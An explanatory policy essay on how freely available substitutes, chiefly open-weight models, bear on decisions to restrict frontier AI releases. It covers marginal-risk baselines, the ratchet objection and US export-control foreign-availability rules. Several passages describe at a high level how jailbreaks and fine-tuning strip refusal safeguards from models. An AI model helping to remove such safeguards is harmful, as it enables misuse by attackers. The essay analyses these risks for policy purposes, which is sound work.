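# When available substitutes should limit restrictions on releasing frontier AI models

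## Restricted release and its substitutes

Restricted release means limiting who may use a new AI model, or what the model will do for them, because its developer or a government judges free use too dangerous. It mostly applies to frontier models, the most capable at a given time. The usual worries are that a model will help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Restrictions range from filters that block certain requests to keeping the model off the market.

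Suppose a developer tests a new model, finds it more dangerous than its predecessors, and can hold it back. Within months, another company, perhaps in another country, may publish a model with much the same capabilities that anyone can download. For someone who wants to do harm, the published model is a substitute if it serves the same purpose about as well. The developer therefore has to decide who should get access to its own model and how long to restrict everyone else. If it withholds the model from everyone indefinitely, the restriction ends up denying people something they can get elsewhere, while hospitals, security teams and researchers who follow the rules go without. Releasing it to everyone at once would give up whatever benefit a delay of those few months could have brought.

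### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text. Anyone with the file and enough hardware to run it can use the model.

American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Customers use these models through an app or an API (a channel by which one program calls another). The model runs on the developer's machines, and customers receive only its answers. A closed model is one that people can reach only in this way, through its developer or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

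The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access. They range from models closed to all outsiders, through apps, APIs and paid fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), to downloadable weights and finally to weights, data and code released without conditions. Most developers who publish weights keep their training data and training code private, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that policy should move beyond a choice between open and closed, which seems right for many purposes. For release decisions, however, one boundary matters far more than the others, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places it at the point where the weights become public.

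*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the leading closed model in early December 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, as the leading open-weight model. It estimates a lag of about three months between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, is the leading American open-weight model. The ranking depends on the skill, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cyber skills.

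In November, the claim that open-weight models were close behind depended largely on one company's release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its comparison of open-weight models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on its general index. The next best, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has 33, followed by GLM-5.3 with 32, the American Inkling 2 Small with 31 and France's Mistral Large 4 with 26.

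### Removable safeguards and irreversible release

Developers protect a model against misuse through refusal training and through separate programs that filter and monitor its use. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines requests such as one for help growing a pathogen. The filters and monitors screen inputs and outputs and flag suspicious accounts for staff. Users of a hosted model face all of these safeguards, but someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the filters and monitors, so that only the refusal training remains.

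Users can also remove refusal training by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies, or by training it directly on the harmful task. This takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in its 2024 report on open weights. It also needs to be done only once, because whoever removes the safeguards can post the altered model for people who don't know how to fine-tune.

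Safeguards on closed models also fail. People get around them with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and sometimes by fine-tuning through the API. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate against the safeguards of current models. But the host of a closed model can then install a fix for every user at once and close the attacker's account, whereas an attacker with an open-weight model can keep using the old version after the developer publishes a corrected one. Attackers can also search open-weight models for flaws without the monitoring that would make the search harder on a closed model, and some of the flaws they find carry over to similar closed models.

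Researchers have looked for safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are downloaded. One of the more promising approaches is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may remove some useful ability. A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and test what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test, from August 2025. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, the company tried to make gpt-oss as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with existing open and closed models. The modified model fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's own closed models. This looks like the right kind of test for a release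 of weights, because it measures how capable outsiders could make the model. The test is still limited, because outsiders can go on improving the model for years after OpenAI stopped testing and published it, using methods that nobody had in 2025.

A developer also can't take back weights once they are released. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people find models, can delist a model, which deters many casual users, but more determined users can look for copies saved or posted elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it, which left no central page to take down.

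A government could probably cut casual use of a very large open-weight model by putting pressure on the companies that host it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the file is about 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes data-centre hardware. Most people will therefore rent it from a hosting company, and Artificial Analysis counts more than fifteen that offer it. NTIA observed that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how well takedown requests and other legal tools work. Pressure on hosts would do little to stop a foreign state, or a criminal group with its own servers, from using the model.

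Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer that restricts a model therefore also takes on a commitment to protect its weights from theft.

### The forms a restriction can take

The lightest restriction lets anyone use the model but applies safeguards to all users, so that the model refuses dangerous requests or a filter stops them. Vetted access gives fuller use of the model to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both approaches applied to the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply through a verification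 programme. Staged release gives more people access over time, so that problems can surface while there are few users. An early Mythos preview went to about 150 organisations from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, and a version for the general public followed in June. Licensing by nationality requires a government permit before foreigners may use the model. Withholding keeps the model from the public altogether, but can be temporary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that Anthropic had at first judged Mythos too dangerous to release.

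A developer can impose any of these restrictions on its own model except the government licence. Many developers have written frontier safety policies that set out in advance when they will do so. Zhang describes these policies as if-then commitments, under which a model that crosses a lower danger threshold may go only to verified users, and one that crosses a higher threshold may not go to the public at all. The policies are largely voluntary, and nobody yet knows how well developers will follow them under commercial pressure.

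Governments can impose the licence, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 for any foreign person's use of Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily switched the models off for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The episode shows how much control a developer keeps over a closed model, since no order could have had that effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

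The US government cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it can put pressure on the American firms that host or use them. An essay in Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Hosts can also act on their own, by refusing to carry a model or by running it behind their own filters.

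### Two opposed intuitions

Many people's first reaction to restricted release is that it must be futile, because if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, an attacker will download the substitute and the restriction will slow only those who obey it. Those who obey do lose real benefits. Open weights let a clinic keep patient records on its own machines, and they let people with little money adapt a model to a language that no large company serves. An essay in Just Security extends the argument to countries, saying that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China and would send the world's users to Chinese models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from Truth on the Market, wants policymakers to drop export controls that miss their aims at serious cost, and to let defensive tools spread widely. An essay in Lawfare calls the belief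 that denying others access keeps the United States ahead a basic fallacy of American AI policy.

There is evidence that people switch to substitutes. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and all open-weight. Axios explains that most corporate work does not need the smartest model available. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a bank's software might well need it. The OpenRouter figures show that good substitutes exist for ordinary work, but the case for a restriction depends on whether one exists for the dangerous task.

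If "someone else will release it" were enough to justify a release, no model would ever be too dangerous to publish, because every lab could make a similar excuse. The leading lab can point to the rivals close behind, and a rival can point to something as dangerous that the leader has already released. NTIA favoured judging a release by the risk it adds to what already exists, but warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases can compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each new release raises the overall risk by 10 per cent, and that everyone agrees 10 per cent is tolerable. After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was, although nobody approved an increase that large. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes the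 middle position that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce the risks.

The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to. A single decision to restrict a model is often futile if everyone else carries on as before, but the complaint about excuses concerns what happens when every developer reasons that way. A government has more reason than a single company to take that complaint seriously, because it can sometimes change what all the developers under its authority do. Even a single company should recognize that the claim that others "will release" a substitute is a prediction. A substitute that people can download today is a very different reason to give up a restriction from one that they expect by spring.

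### Closed access and released weights

Substitutes weaken the case both for restricting a closed model and for keeping weights private, but the two decisions differ in whether mistakes can be corrected. A developer can quickly loosen or tighten the limits on a hosted model, although tightening them doesn't undo harm already done. Withholding weights for too long delays users' access, and the developer can end that delay at any time by publishing them. If the developer publishes weights too early, nobody can reverse the release.

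This asymmetry should make a developer slower to publish weights than to open a hosted service, even when the same substitute bears on both decisions. How much slower depends on whether the substitute already exists. If the people of concern can already download a model that serves them equally well, somebody else has taken the irreversible step and another release may add little. NTIA reasoned this way when it said that limits on weights work best on models not yet widely released, and that officials should compare a future model with the open weights already available. If the substitute is only expected, the developer who publishes first takes the irreversible step based on a forecast.

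Most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released, so, as NTIA noted, the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may appear only after their release. If the model is hosted instead, the developer can still act on that evidence.

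## Choosing the harm and the comparison

A new model may have a good substitute for one purpose and none for another, and a substitute that works for a trained hacker may be useless to a beginner. So before asking whether a substitute exists, a decision-maker has to name one harm, one type of user who might cause it, and one baseline, which is what that user could do without the new model.

"Cyber risk" is too broad a harm to assess as a whole. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for often lumping cyber threats together, although finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analysis. Naming the harm also shows how much substitutes matter. They matter for deliberate misuse because an attacker who can't use one model may turn to another. Accidents work differently, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues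 (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. If a chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will probably hurt more people, since the harm grows with the number of users.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the misuse risk these models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. To estimate it, they adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps. They tried these steps on two harms: attackers using a model to find software flaws automatically, and people using one to make fake sexual images of someone without consent.

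1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Software flaws interest everyone from lone hackers to states. The makers of fake images are mostly individuals and online groups.
2. Work out how much of the harm happens anyway. Hackers have long had fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks. Image-makers had Photoshop and face-swapping software, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
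3. List the existing defences. Companies layer their security and pay outsiders to report flaws. A nonprofit coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm. The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had used one successfully to automate the search for flaws. People were already making vast numbers of fake images with them, and could tune a model to depict a particular person.
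5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can run the same models on their own code, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop their spread.
6. State the assumptions. The software analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

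They concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for fake images. The images are the more instructive case, because open-weight models made the harm worse even though many older tools already existed. Photoshop can produce the same picture, but someone who doesn't know how to use it would find it a poor substitute.

The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong. The gaps left the marginal risk unproven, but did not show that it is low. The framework alone also can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits or account for the downsides of holding a model back, and it covers only the risks that people have already thought of.

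### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. First, the risk had to be greater with downloadable weights than with a comparable closed model. Second, it had to exceed the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. Third, as a test for substitutes, it had to exceed the risk from weights that people could already download.

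NTIA found such risks hard to assess on the evidence it had. Its *Recommendations* neither endorsed restrictions on weights nor ruled them out for the future. The report advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and consider acting once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also advised tracking the lag between closed and open-weight models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

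NTIA's conditions suit the question it faced, about publishing weights, but they fit hosted models badly. If a model gives dangerous help equally well through an app and as a download, the first condition excludes that risk. A developer deciding whether to release the app should drop this condition and keep the other two.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of the evidence has changed. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also find growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks, so the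 low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to software flaws needs to be reassessed.

Researchers have also become stricter about which version of an open-weight model to test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommends that developers assess the most that a well-resourced user could get out of the weights. The same standard should apply to the substitute. Comparing a new model with an old one that still refuses harmful requests makes the new model look more dangerous than it is, because an attacker would use a version of the old model with its safeguards disabled.

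Others have tried to quantify the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds a separate model for each pairing of attacker and crime, such as phishing by low-level criminals or ransomware against a small business by more capable criminals. Each model starts from the risk without AI and adds the effect of AI. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the starting figures come from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. That works for phishing, which happens every day, but it will work much less well for an engineered pandemic because there is no historical frequency to draw on.

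"Marginal risk" has become a standard phrase in company safety policies, often without a stated baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* both criticise this inconsistency. The latter reviews the policies and sorts baselines into two families. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025) also addresses the choice of baseline. Developers could remedy the inconsistency with almost no effort by stating which baseline they used.

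### Four baselines for one release

The two families cover at least four baselines that matter for a restriction. In the first, the attacker has no AI, only the skills, contacts and tools that people had before language models. In the second, the attacker has today's search engines and textbooks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that uplift studies of weapons and cyber risks typically use this second baseline. In the third, the attacker has existing closed models with their safeguards on, and in the fourth, the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Developers sometimes also compare a model with human experts or with their own previous model. Those comparisons help track progress, but they don't describe what an attacker would otherwise have used.

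An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose small criminal groups with competent but not expert computer skills try to break into clinics through unpatched flaws. With a new model that has no safeguards, 30 per cent of the groups succeed.

| What the group has instead | Success rate | Added by the new model | Extra break-ins per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 26 points | 260 |
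| Search engines and textbooks | 6% | 24 points | 240 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 10% | 20 points | 200 |
| Best open-weight model, safeguards removed | 28% | 2 points | 20 |

The new model looks disastrous for clinics when compared with the no-AI baseline, but close to harmless when compared with the open-weight model. Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The 260 measures how dangerous this kind of AI is, which a health ministry needs to know when it decides how much to spend on patching. The 20 measures how many break-ins a restriction on the new model could prevent if the criminals would otherwise use the open-weight one, so the last row is usually the one to use when deciding whether to restrict access.

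It is also the hardest row to measure. In a trial with 100 groups on each side, chance alone would typically move the difference by about six points, so the trial could not reliably detect a true gap of two points. That would take roughly 8,000 groups on each side. A developer may therefore accurately report "no significant increase over existing models" and still release a somewhat more dangerous model.

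### Why users have different substitutes

The last row applies only to people who would switch. According to Williams and colleagues, one company can relax its safeguards without adding to misuse only if attackers know that the riskier model exists, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to, since models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

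Novices are the least likely to switch, because they may know only the famous apps and never learn that another model would help them more. If the criminal groups in the example also knew only the famous apps, their baseline would be the closed models with safeguards, and releasing the new model without safeguards would add 20 points instead of two. Filters on a popular app can therefore keep preventing harm by novices after a good open-weight substitute appears.

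But other people can improve a novice's options. Tse and colleagues divide users into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They argue that how the tiers interact matters more than any single tier, because ordinary users can run a model that a professional team has altered. A developer who relies on novices' lack of knowledge should check every few months what is circulating and how easy it is to use.

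A small, skilled group can fine-tune models of moderate size and already has conventional hacking tools, so an open-weight model is a realistic substitute for it. Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the very largest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much hardware and skill. That seems right for fine-tuning but is less convincing for ordinary use, since a group can rent access from a hosting company.

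A state has its own specialists and secret data, and perhaps its own models, and it would keep most of these if denied a public app. The relevant question for a state is whether the new model can do something that its own people can't. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, contrasts the threat of people with low or moderate skill making known chemical weapons with that of highly skilled people developing new biological ones. A model that explains known methods clearly might greatly help the less skilled group but add nothing for a government that already employs weapons chemists. NTIA likewise expected the marginal cyber risk to vary with the type of attack and with what the attackers could already do.

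### The ratchet objection

If each release is compared with the latest substitute, every release can pass the test while the total risk climbs, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the chance of a certain catastrophe starts at 1 per cent a year, and each of the ten releases imagined earlier raises it by a tenth of its current level. A developer who tolerates any increase below 15 per cent would approve all ten, and the risk would reach 2.59 per cent a year.

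Steps of that size are easy to approve without much scrutiny. Raman and colleagues give a 10 per cent rise on a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of an increase that testers might detect but not call substantial. They want developers to treat such rises as a reason to investigate further. They also explain that open weights make the problem worse, because a company can lower the baseline by withdrawing a closed model, but the contribution from published weights can only grow.

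Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If regulators apply it consistently, safety can only stay the same or improve. The comparison used for AI models instead takes the most dangerous model available as its standard.

The problem can also arise without a long series of releases. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers who are each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2 per cent, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96 per cent. Each developer could therefore truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the risk, even though a disaster is nearly certain.

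### Three replies

One reply is to fix the baseline at a date and compare every later model with the world as it was then. In the series of ten, a developer who allowed a rise of no more than 50 per cent over the starting point would withhold the fifth release, which would bring the total rise to 61 per cent. Frontier Model Forum credits fixed standards with consistency but worries that they could handicap a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. Their more basic fault as a guide to restriction is that they ignore substitutes altogether. A developer using the no-AI baseline would credit a restriction with preventing 260 break-ins when it might prevent 20, and would keep withholding a model even if anyone could download an identical one.

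A cap on total risk deals with the climb more directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, favour stating how much risk is too much, for example by limiting the rise in the probability that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage. The cap has to cover all models together, because a separate limit on each model would let total risk keep climbing. A cap of 2 per cent a year would block the eighth release in the series. If better defences reduced the risk, for example because hospitals patched faster, the cap would leave room for further releases. This fits Tse and colleagues' view that the right threshold depends on how well a society can absorb the harm.

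Nobody can measure total risk with much confidence. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and that the evidence on them is thin, which is why developers turned to marginal risk. A cap on total risk also restricts whoever comes last. The eighth developer in the series raises the risk by the same proportion as each of the other seven, but is the only one refused. No single company controls the total, so one or more governments would have to enforce the cap.

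Defenders of the marginal comparison can also reply that a restriction cannot undo existing risk. If the eighth release has taken the risk to 2.14 per cent, withholding a ninth model that is no more useful to any attacker leaves it at 2.14 per cent. Raman and colleagues oppose basing decisions about open-weight releases on comparisons with earlier ones, because they see a slippery slope. But the slope comes from small increases, together with tests too weak to detect them, and not from releases that add nothing. The reply therefore works only for a model that is clearly no better than its substitute at the harmful task, not for one that is probably a little better. Developers could guard against the second case by comparing each model's result with a baseline from a fixed date as well as with the latest substitute, and by requiring stronger evidence of no increase as the running total grows.

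Even where the reply holds, it doesn't settle who is responsible. Williams and colleagues compare the AI companies to five asbestos mines that employ the same worker in turn. Exposure at any two mines is enough to cause a fatal cancer, so each mine can argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

The examples of the mines and the three reckless developers suggest that the right baseline depends on what the decision-maker controls. One company can't control its rivals' models, so withholding its own reduces the risk by 3.2 percentage points. A government with authority over all three developers could remove all 99.2 points, so it should compare their plans with a world in which none of them goes ahead. Both should include weights that people have already downloaded in the baseline, because neither can recall them.

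## The export-control test for substitutes

US export law has had a formal test for substitutes since 1977. Companies need a licence to sell certain sensitive goods or technology abroad, but refusing one achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent from another country. Export lawyers call this situation foreign availability.

The current test is in *Part 768* of the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Foreign availability exists when the Commerce Secretary determines that a country can get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. The Secretary then lifts the control, unless the President overrides the finding.

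Most of these rules suit manufactured goods better than AI models. They are still worth studying because they commit the government in advance to four criteria and a deadline, which is a much stronger commitment than a general promise to consider substitutes.

### How the test developed

The US *Export Administration Amendments of 1977* barred the President from imposing national-security controls on goods that he found to be freely available abroad in significant quantities and comparable quality. He could make an exception if there was adequate evidence that lifting the control would harm national security, but he then had to start negotiating with the foreign governments concerned to eliminate the substitute.

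The *Export Administration Act of 1979* extended the rule to controls imposed for foreign-policy reasons and required the Commerce Secretary to review foreign availability continuously. The Secretary could no longer require a licence if foreign supplies made the requirement "ineffective in achieving" the control's purpose. A company's uncorroborated claim was not enough to show this.

Congress amended the Act in 1985 and 1988, and the US Code's *National security controls* (2015) gives the resulting text. The amendments shifted the burden of proof by requiring the Secretary to accept an exporter's claim if reasonable evidence supported it, unless reliable evidence contradicted it. Controls that the United States maintained alone now expired after six months. The government could renew them only if the Secretary had found no foreign availability, or, for up to a year, while the President was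 negotiating with other countries to join them.

Either the developer or the agency could reasonably bear the burden of proof. A developer has a commercial reason to exaggerate how good a rival's model is, and an agency defending its own control may rely on secret evidence that outsiders cannot check. Who bears the burden matters less for open-weight models than for most goods, because each side can run the substitute and show the other its results.

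### Available-in-fact

An item is available-in-fact to a country if someone produces it there or the country can obtain it from a third country. BIS accepts many kinds of evidence for this, including sales receipts, shipping documents, advertisements, eyewitness reports of the item in operation, and a copy of the source country's export laws showing that the country does not control the item. BIS usually wants several kinds together.

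Under the amended 1979 Act, goods still counted as available to a controlled country (roughly, an adversary) if the supplier government's export restrictions were ineffective. Putting an item on a control list did not prove that the controls worked.

Downloadable weights easily meet this criterion, since an official can download the file and run it on rented hardware. A foreign closed model takes more investigation, because its developer may turn some users away and officials need to find out whether those refusals work. If a foreign company officially bars certain customers but sells access to anyone who gives a false name and a working credit card, its model is, for security purposes, available to those customers.

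A model that a foreign lab has only announced is not yet available-in-fact. BIS does make forecasts, however. Gonzalez and Koren, two BIS division directors, list "assess timelines to parity" among the agency's tasks in their slide presentation *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*. They also advise setting control levels above what is available abroad. For AI as well, it seems sensible to use forecasts to help decide whether a new restriction is worth imposing, but to wait for a working substitute before lifting one on grounds of availability.

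Part 768 measures availability country by country, which makes sense when the concern is a foreign army. Most misuse of AI models involves smaller groups and individuals, so a test for AI would have to measure availability by type of user instead.

### Non-US source

Part 768 defines a non-US source as a person located outside the jurisdiction of the United States. Evidence of a non-US source can include the names and addresses of foreign manufacturers, a report that a manufacturer has no financial or administrative link to an American company, or a list of components and where they come from. A claimant should also explain how far the foreign item depends on American technology and give the value of any controlled American parts in it.

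The Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would probably pass. The questions about American technology are harder to answer for a model than for a machine. A Chinese lab might have trained its model on American chips, or copied some of an American model's ability through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. That dependence could give the US government some influence over the lab's next model, but not over weights the lab has already published, because weights, unlike machines, don't need spare parts.

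Amazon's Ergo shows a bigger problem with this criterion. Ergo does not seem to count as a foreign substitute because it is American, even though people in any country can download it. Excluding American products is reasonable for ordinary goods, because if the only other supplier is American, the government can control that supplier too, and the foreign buyer gets nothing. But controlling Amazon today would not remove Ergo from the computers of people who already have it.

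A claimant could argue that a foreign website with a copy of Ergo is itself a non-US source, since the definition depends on where a person is located. But BIS's examples of evidence are mostly about foreign manufacture and foreign technology, so it is unclear whether officials would agree. Someone deciding whether a restriction on an AI model still works should not let the answer depend on this point. As with the choice of baseline, a better criterion would be what the decision-maker can shut off. The US government cannot shut off American weights that people have already downloaded.

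### Sufficient quantity

A sufficient quantity is the amount that would make the control ineffective. For a controlled country, Part 768 defines it as enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential. A few prototypes would therefore not normally be enough. BIS looks for serial production, foreign inventories, spare factory capacity, civilian use of the item, or an expert estimate of how much the country needs.

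Copying weights costs almost nothing, so an official can learn very little from the number of copies. The scarce input is the computing power to run them. If each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, a user needs 20 chips to hold the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and some more to run it. A criminal group can rent that much from a hosting company. A government that wanted a thousand separate copies running around the clock would need more than 20,000 chips.

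The quantity needed also depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a single step in making a pathogen may need only a few hundred answers from a model, while searching all the software that a country's banks use for unknown flaws could take millions. A substitute can therefore be available in sufficient quantity for the pathogen work long before it is for the software search. Chip controls may also limit how much a state can use a substitute whose weights are freely available, so a government has reason to assess its chip controls and model controls together.

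BIS's list of evidence allows officials to treat it as a sign of sufficient supply if foreign countries are not trying to buy an item in the West. This carries over especially well to AI, where the equivalent would be whether the people a restriction is meant to stop are still trying to get around it. If state-linked hackers keep opening fraudulent accounts to reach an American model, they probably don't regard the open-weight alternatives as good enough, or can't run enough copies of them. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of them may want the American model's outputs for distillation or find the model cheaper to use.

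### Comparable quality

To be of comparable quality, a foreign item must have the characteristics that the Commerce Control List, the official catalogue of controlled items, specifies for its American counterpart. It must also be similar in the key characteristics listed in Part 768, which are function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and "any other attribute relevant to the purpose" of the control.

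That last phrase is the most useful part of the definition for AI. If the government restricts a model for its ability to find unknown software flaws, the foreign model has to be comparable at finding them. A general benchmark can't show that. GLM-5.3, Barry's first choice for cyber skills, is well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's general index, so an official who relied on the index would have picked the wrong substitute to test.

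Among the other characteristics, technological approach should matter little, because two models can help an attacker equally well even if they work differently inside. Service life favours the substitute, since nobody can withdraw downloaded weights.

As evidence of quality, BIS accepts operating manuals, user statements, comparative evaluations by independent laboratories, comparisons of what two machines produce, and a sample of the foreign item. A sample of an open-weight model is the complete product, so officials can remove its safeguards and test it directly against the restricted model.

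The rules don't define how close two items must be to count as comparable, and the wording of the statute has changed. The 1979 Act required foreign goods of "sufficient quality" to make the control ineffective, and the amended version required "comparable quality". For AI, the two standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a restricted model can find 90 of the 100 flaws in a hospital's network and an open-weight model can find 60. The two are hardly comparable, but the open-weight model may be sufficient for an attacker who needs only one way in. Against a well-defended network with a single obscure flaw, an attack might succeed only with the stronger model. An official should therefore ask what the attacker needs to accomplish before deciding how large a difference in quality matters.

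Part 768 also contains a looser standard, "similar quality", for items available without effective restrictions to countries outside the controlled group. An item that meets it stays controlled but becomes eligible for expedited licensing, in which an application is approved automatically unless BIS denies it in time. BIS currently lists no items for this procedure, but the idea could be useful for AI. A substitute nearly as good as a restricted model might justify faster approval of vetted users, while full release would still require an equally good one.

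### From filing to decision

Any party can file a claim of foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Technology Evaluation*, which gives guidance to companies, mainly addresses exporters losing sales to less restricted foreign competitors. A technical advisory committee of industry and government members can certify that an item in its field is available to a controlled country. The Secretary can also start an assessment without a claim.

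A company has 90 days after being refused a licence to challenge the refusal on these grounds. If it wins, it gets a licence for only the items, countries and quantities in its application. A company that wants the whole control lifted can file at any time.

BIS first checks whether the claim has enough evidence. If so, it opens an assessment, publishes a notice and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for what they know. The Secretary then has four months to decide, and one more month to tell the claimant in writing and publish the result. A decision on an advisory committee's certification is due within 90 days. Assessments that the Secretary starts have no deadline.

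The four months run from the day BIS opens the assessment. The amended 1979 Act was stricter. Its deadline ran from the day the government received the claim, and it set a penalty that Part 768 lacks: if the government failed to publish its answer on time, it lost the power to require a licence for those goods.

A 2014 case shows how long this can take. According to the Federal Register (2015), a semiconductor trade association filed a claim on 16 July 2014 about plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into chips. BIS opened its assessment on 8 September. Officials visited a Chinese company that made such machines and a Chinese chip factory that used one, and concluded that all four criteria were met. The notice appeared on 9 February 2015, nearly seven months after the claim. In May 2015, a rule published in the Federal Register made the machines eligible for a licence exception.

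Seven months is a long time for an AI model. Suppose the government restricts a new model, and a Chinese lab publishes an equivalent three months later, about the lag Raschka estimates. The American developer files a claim that day, and BIS takes about two months to accept the claim, as it did with the etching machines.

| Months since the control began | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | Equivalent open-weight model appears, and the developer files |
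| 5 | BIS opens its assessment |
| 9 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision |
| 10 | Deadline for publishing the result or an override by the President |
| 16 | A six-month override ends |
| 28 | An override with the full extension ends |

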